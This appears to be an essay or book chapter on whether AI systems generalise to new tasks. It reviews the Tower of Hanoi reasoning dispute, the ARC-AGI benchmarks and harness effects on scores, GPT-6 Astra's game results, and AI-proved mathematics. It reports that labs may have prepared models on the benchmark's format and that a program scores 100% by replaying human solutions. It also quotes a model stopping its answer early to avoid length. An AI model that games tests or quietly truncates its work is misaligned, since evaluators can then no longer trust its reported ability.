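In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

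On small puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. This happened to all the reasoning models tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

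In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the tests were at fault. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three. The puzzle's rules about who may be together make this impossible with six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every such case as a failure. Lawsen also argues that long lists of moves test whether a model can avoid slips more than whether it can reason. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error only 36% of the time. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three newer models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

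Neither side's case is complete. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but most models failed before nine, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short even when they have room to continue, and quotes one whose output said it would stop to avoid a long answer. The impossible river crossings don't explain all the failures either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi. Familiarity could also have affected Lawsen's test, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it.

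As with long multiplication, the weakness matters less once a model can run code, because it can write a short program that lists all 32,767 moves for 15 disks.

### What remains after the task

Most of this adaptation is temporary, whether it happens in the prompt or through test-time training, which changes the model's parameters. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each ARC-AGI puzzle, and in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's October 2026 experiments the network still started each puzzle from the same saved state. Solving earlier puzzles therefore doesn't affect how well these systems do on later ones, whereas a person who had solved 400 puzzles would probably be better at the next one.

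Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge from successive tasks without losing earlier knowledge. One approach is to keep the model's parameters fixed and save notes, which the model rereads when it needs them. This works for facts and instructions that fit in the prompt, but the model has to find the right note each time, and it gets no better at skills that are hard to put into words.

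Updating the parameters could make such skills last, but new training can damage old abilities that depend on the same parameters, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Tasks can interfere even when a model learns them together. In the experiments with shared adapters, the model solved seven fewer ARC-AGI puzzles with one adapter for all of them than with separate adapters, but sharing improved the results on BIG-Bench Hard. Akyürek and colleagues think the puzzles' updates conflict because the puzzles all look alike, while sharing helps on the verbal tasks because they come with instructions that distinguish them and some involve related skills.

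Chollet proposes storing what a system learns as programs. In Deep Learning with Python, he describes a shared library to which AI systems would add every reusable function they discover, much as programmers publish code for others. A system that had worked out how to reverse a row could call that function in any later puzzle, and adding a new function would not overwrite an old one. Programs would suit exact procedures best. For skills based on similarity, such as recognising a new kind of beetle, Chollet would also store trained network modules, which somebody would still have to train.

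## How do current systems perform on new kinds of task?

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has released two more. The table combines descriptions of all three versions and human results from the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), with the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

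| Version | Launch | Task | How people did | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | About 5 minutes per puzzle | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Work out how to win a game without instructions | At least two of ten people finished each game | 100% |

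Models took more than five years to do well on version 1, but on version 3 they went from under 1% to 99.9% in just over five months.

### Two sets of puzzles

Every puzzle in version 1 has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. LeGris and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested people on the 800 public puzzles, allowing three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half, and 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

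The first contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. By Chollet's count, they grew about 50,000-fold after 2019, but those that answered without reasoning first still solved about 10%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

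ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles of the first version but made them require longer reasoning. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only those that people could solve. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, using a model with four billion parameters. Commercial models had passed 40% by the end of that year, and Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026.

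ARC Prize suspects that the labs had prepared for its puzzle format. The puzzle files store each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The model's training data must have contained ARC-AGI puzzles.

A lab can go much further than this by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one from training. According to a Fast Company interview reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" and expected it to happen with version 3 too, though at greater expense. If he is right, high scores on version 2 come partly from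 local generalisation between very similar puzzles. The colour codes alone don't prove this, because ARC Prize publishes training puzzles, and a model can learn the format from those without having seen the rule behind a particular hidden puzzle.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner.

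The designers tried to rule out help from earlier knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The games rely only on basic expectations about objects, space, simple physics and agents, the core knowledge that psychologists study in infants. ARC Prize considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

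Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize accepted only games that at least two of them finished. It describes the games as 100% solvable by people, though a typical person may not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions by the model)²

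with a small bonus for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that the baseline is 20 actions on every level. A model that takes 20 actions on the first level and 40 on the second, and then gets stuck, scores

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 10%

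A system can therefore make some progress and still score low, and to score high it must finish the games and learn them quickly. OpenAI estimated from the public game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### How models failed in May

For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, the foundation went through 160 recorded games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Three kinds of failure kept recurring:

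- **A correct observation that led nowhere.** This was the most common. In cd82, Opus noticed by its fourth step that a key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan.
- **The wrong comparison.** Models took the games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and other games they knew, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense there.
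- **A win without understanding.** In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 generated more theories, including correct ones, but didn't settle on one. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

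The wrong comparisons resemble the shortcuts that image classifiers learn. People make the same kind of mistake, like the players who headed for the princess in Dubey and colleagues' altered video game. The other two failures may be partly due to how ARC Prize ran the test.

### The dispute over memory

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize used one simple harness for every model to make the scores comparable. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that this harness severely limited the memory of OpenAI's models. These models reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters,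 the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. If a model works out a rule but loses the reasoning that led to it, it has to start again on the next move. Some of what looked in May like a failure to learn may therefore have been forgetting, at least for GPT-5.5.

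Five days earlier, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be compared directly with Opus 5's score, because it came from the public games, which are easier. In ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

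*ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment that supports that distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Help designed around known games may be useless in a new one, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of any game.

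### From 63% to 100%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 hidden games with both harnesses, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
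| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. On OpenAI's harness, where Astra scored 99.9%, the company estimated that Sol would score about 30%, according to a forum comment by intenex. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, so Constantin's headline overstates the harness's effect.

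The bottom row of the table, where reasoning was turned off, is hard to explain. The model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet OpenAI's harness still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The summaries of earlier play may account for most of that gain. On the standard harness, Astra also did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, perhaps because at low effort it left more of its thinking in the private text that the harness discards.

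ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still believes that a truly general system should be able to win with the standard harness by choosing good notes. But people playing these games don't immediately forget why they made each move, so OpenAI's harness seems closer to the conditions of the human testers. It also made the test cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

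Other companies caught up within weeks. The table shows some of the scores that ARC Prize lists for models released in September or later.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
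| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 do equally well on version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles and nearly equally well on version 2, but on the games one scores 2.6% and the other 72.4%. Success on the puzzles therefore doesn't guarantee success on a new format. This result would be expected if some models had learned to solve ARC-AGI puzzles in particular, without becoming much better at handling novelty. The scoring exaggerates the difference because it squares the efficiency and gives little weight to early levels. The harness may also matter, since ARC Prize lists a single score for each model without naming the harness used.

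### What Astra did in the games

Astra's notes show how it kept track of an unfamiliar game. In one, it had to change the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, and wrote

extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

which is a plan in three steps, with the numbers 8 and 10 standing for colours. In another it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction. Nobody had given Astra this notation. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

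The notes address the first failure from May, in which Opus 4.7 identified what individual keys did but didn't turn this into a plan. Astra recorded each effect as a rule it could combine with others, then worked out a sequence of actions from the rules.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This closely resembles program synthesis as Chollet describes it, except that the language model handles everything, from guessing the rules to writing the search.

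With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as few actions as people do. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could win.

This result is directly relevant to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, because the number of actions a player takes measures how much experience it needs to learn a game. It is stronger evidence of intelligence in that sense than a high score in a game that a network has practised for years. But the number of actions doesn't account for thinking time or note-taking, which also contribute to learning. Astra could think between actions without a time limit and keep written notes, while the human testers had about 20 minutes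 per game and no scratch pad.

People were also much cheaper. Their fee came to about $12.78 per game, while Astra's best run cost

$18,817 ÷ 55 games ≈ $342 per game

or about 27 times as much. Prices for AI change quickly, so this is a weak reason to doubt Astra's ability. It does show that the model was efficient in actions and not in the resources behind them.

### How new were the games?

OpenAI could not have trained Astra on the 55 hidden games unless the games leaked, which ARC Prize considers a small risk, but it could have trained Astra on similar ones. ARC Prize had released three games in July 2025 and a full public set in March 2026, which is enough to show a lab what kinds of game to generate. OpenAI states in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but the footnote doesn't cover the training data.

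Preparation of this kind would make the result less impressive but would not fully explain it. Human testers also have years of experience with games and screens, and practice on invented games teaches a general habit of exploring, guessing rules and testing them. To count as extreme generalisation in Chollet's sense, that habit would have to work in situations nobody prepared the model for. The hidden games test this only partly, because they use the same screen, controls and style of design as the public ones.

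Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% officially, but the vendor Strands Agents reports that it reached 99.95% with the vendor's harness. If the higher score came from the hidden games, much of the ability that Astra showed already existed in July and needed only better memory or tools. A score on the public games would be much weaker evidence, since ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

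The games are also simpler than the world in ways that help a program. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can establish a rule from one or two observations. They have a fixed goal, and the screen confirms each win. EMPA, a 2021 game-playing program, learned quickly partly because its designers built in assumptions like these. Outside games, a doctor learns far less from trying a treatment on one patient, and a manager may not know after a year whether a decision was right.

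Models can also reach a correct answer using the wrong rule. In 2025, a group led by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tested reasoning models, including o3, on ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles that each involve one concept, such as "inside" or "on top of". The models had to produce the grid and state the rule in words. When given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people or better, but their rules relied on surface details, such as the numerical values of the colours, much more often than people's did. When given pictures instead, models often described the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

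Accuracy alone can make a model's grasp of an idea look better or worse than it is. The study predates Astra by about a year, so its results may not apply to that model. Version 3 makes accidental success harder, because later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. For example, Opus 4.7 got through one level of ka59 with a false theory about clicking, but the theory failed on the next. A model that finishes nearly all the levels in few actions must have a description of the games accurate enough to predict them, though a person might describe them differently.

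### Is it general intelligence?

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed it had reached AGI but left users to decide. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, just as efficiently. It called Astra a step change in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call it AGI, because the games have a narrow format and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

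The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need explicit symbols to reason reliably. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he felt vindicated by the notes, which he described as symbolic world models. He considered their robustness the key question and expected many problems on open-ended tasks. He regretted that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether Astra uses the notes to decide how to play or mostly to record decisions it has reached in another way. The large effect of the harness suggests that what the model can read from earlier turns matters a great deal.

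If Astra's ability to adapt were fully general, one would expect large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests too. OpenAI's own figures are mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
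| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Some of these gains are large, so Astra's progress wasn't confined to games. On other kinds of work it was only slightly better than its predecessor.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of the games. No lab can have trained a model on the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, and any solution would be new to the developers as well as to the system.

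On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. Suppose someone wants to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A standard method always separates at least about 88% as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

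*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect errors. Moshkovitz found that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long code and the short code that researchers already knew. She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thinks one may exist.

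The other results included a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely new approach, and a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007. Most experts had expected the answer to be no, so a system that only reproduced the prevailing opinion in its training data would have tried to prove the opposite. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem.

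These proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that models can only retrieve and slightly adapt what they have seen. A new code may still recombine familiar mathematical parts, but most human inventions also recombine familiar parts, and Chollet himself thinks new situations are mostly new combinations of familiar elements.

It is less clear where the proofs belong on the 2019 spectrum of generalisation. Proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task, and models have trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. Extreme generalisation means handling a new kind of task with little experience of anything similar. A simple game with unknown rules is therefore a purer test of it than the Unique Games Conjecture, although the game is far easier.

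Software can also reliably confirm that a mathematical proof is correct, and a lab can use this check in training and to discard failed attempts. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* named two conditions for automating a field with reasoning models: the model must know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both. There is no such check for the clarity of an explanation, and the same work was poorly explained. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it.

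Marcus suspected that Astra, like other recent models, does best in fields where someone can verify the answers. The ARC-AGI games fit this description, because a program can check whether the player has won. If he is right, near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model would run a school or choose a research question. His suspicion is hard to test, because answers to open-ended tasks are hard to verify, which makes progress difficult to measure as well as to train for. Part of any apparent gap between the two kinds of task could therefore be due to poor measurement.

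### Chollet's predictions

In 2017, Chollet wrongly predicted that no network would learn to write a codebase from a product description. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper he co-wrote, predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering.

He also said that no amount of data would enable a network to reason, plan for the long term or manipulate data in an algorithm-like way. This claim has failed too for systems built around deep networks. The proofs required long and original reasoning, and Astra planned sequences of moves in games it had never seen. His example of applying the scientific method is harder to judge. Astra guessed rules and tested them by experiment, but only in games with clean, plentiful evidence.

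He made a weaker claim about sorting, which he called only "tremendously difficult" for a network to learn. A network is an inefficient way to sort, but Zhou and colleagues' small transformers learned to sort even lists longer than those in training.

These claims have held up much better when limited to networks that answer in one pass, with no reasoning, search or further learning while they work on the task. Scaling alone raised scores on version 1 to only about 10%, and the large jump came when o3 reasoned at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026 when they answered without test-time adaptation. The fixed depth of one-pass networks is another reason to expect limits.

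In 2017, however, Chollet did not limit his claim to a single pass through the network. His 2025 textbook makes an exception for systems that search or learn during a task. This is a reasonable refinement, but by making it he concedes that a continuous network can be the main component of a system that does what he had ruled out.

The boundary is also less clear now. Astra scored 96.7% on the games in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none. It still saw the result of every action and a record of earlier play, so this was not one pass, and the result doesn't contradict the narrow claim. But it shows that a system can adapt very well without long private reasoning before each move.

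His claims from 2025 have fared unevenly:

- Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Nobody outside the labs can test this properly, because companies rarely publish results for pretrained models alone. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.
- In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he expected the field to move towards systems that adapt to new problems and develop solutions much as programmers do. Astra's game-specific programs fit this description closely.
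- The experiments on combining skills contradict his textbook's statement that language models cannot compose functions.

The paper on version 3, from spring 2026, said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. Within six months, Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency in the games, and OpenAI's models had invented the new code for the Unique Games Conjecture. Neither result shows both efficiency and innovation on that scale, because the games didn't require such innovation and OpenAI's mathematical work didn't measure efficiency. But the paper's claim now looks much less secure than it did in March. After Astra's release, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera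 previsão de AGI* (2026).
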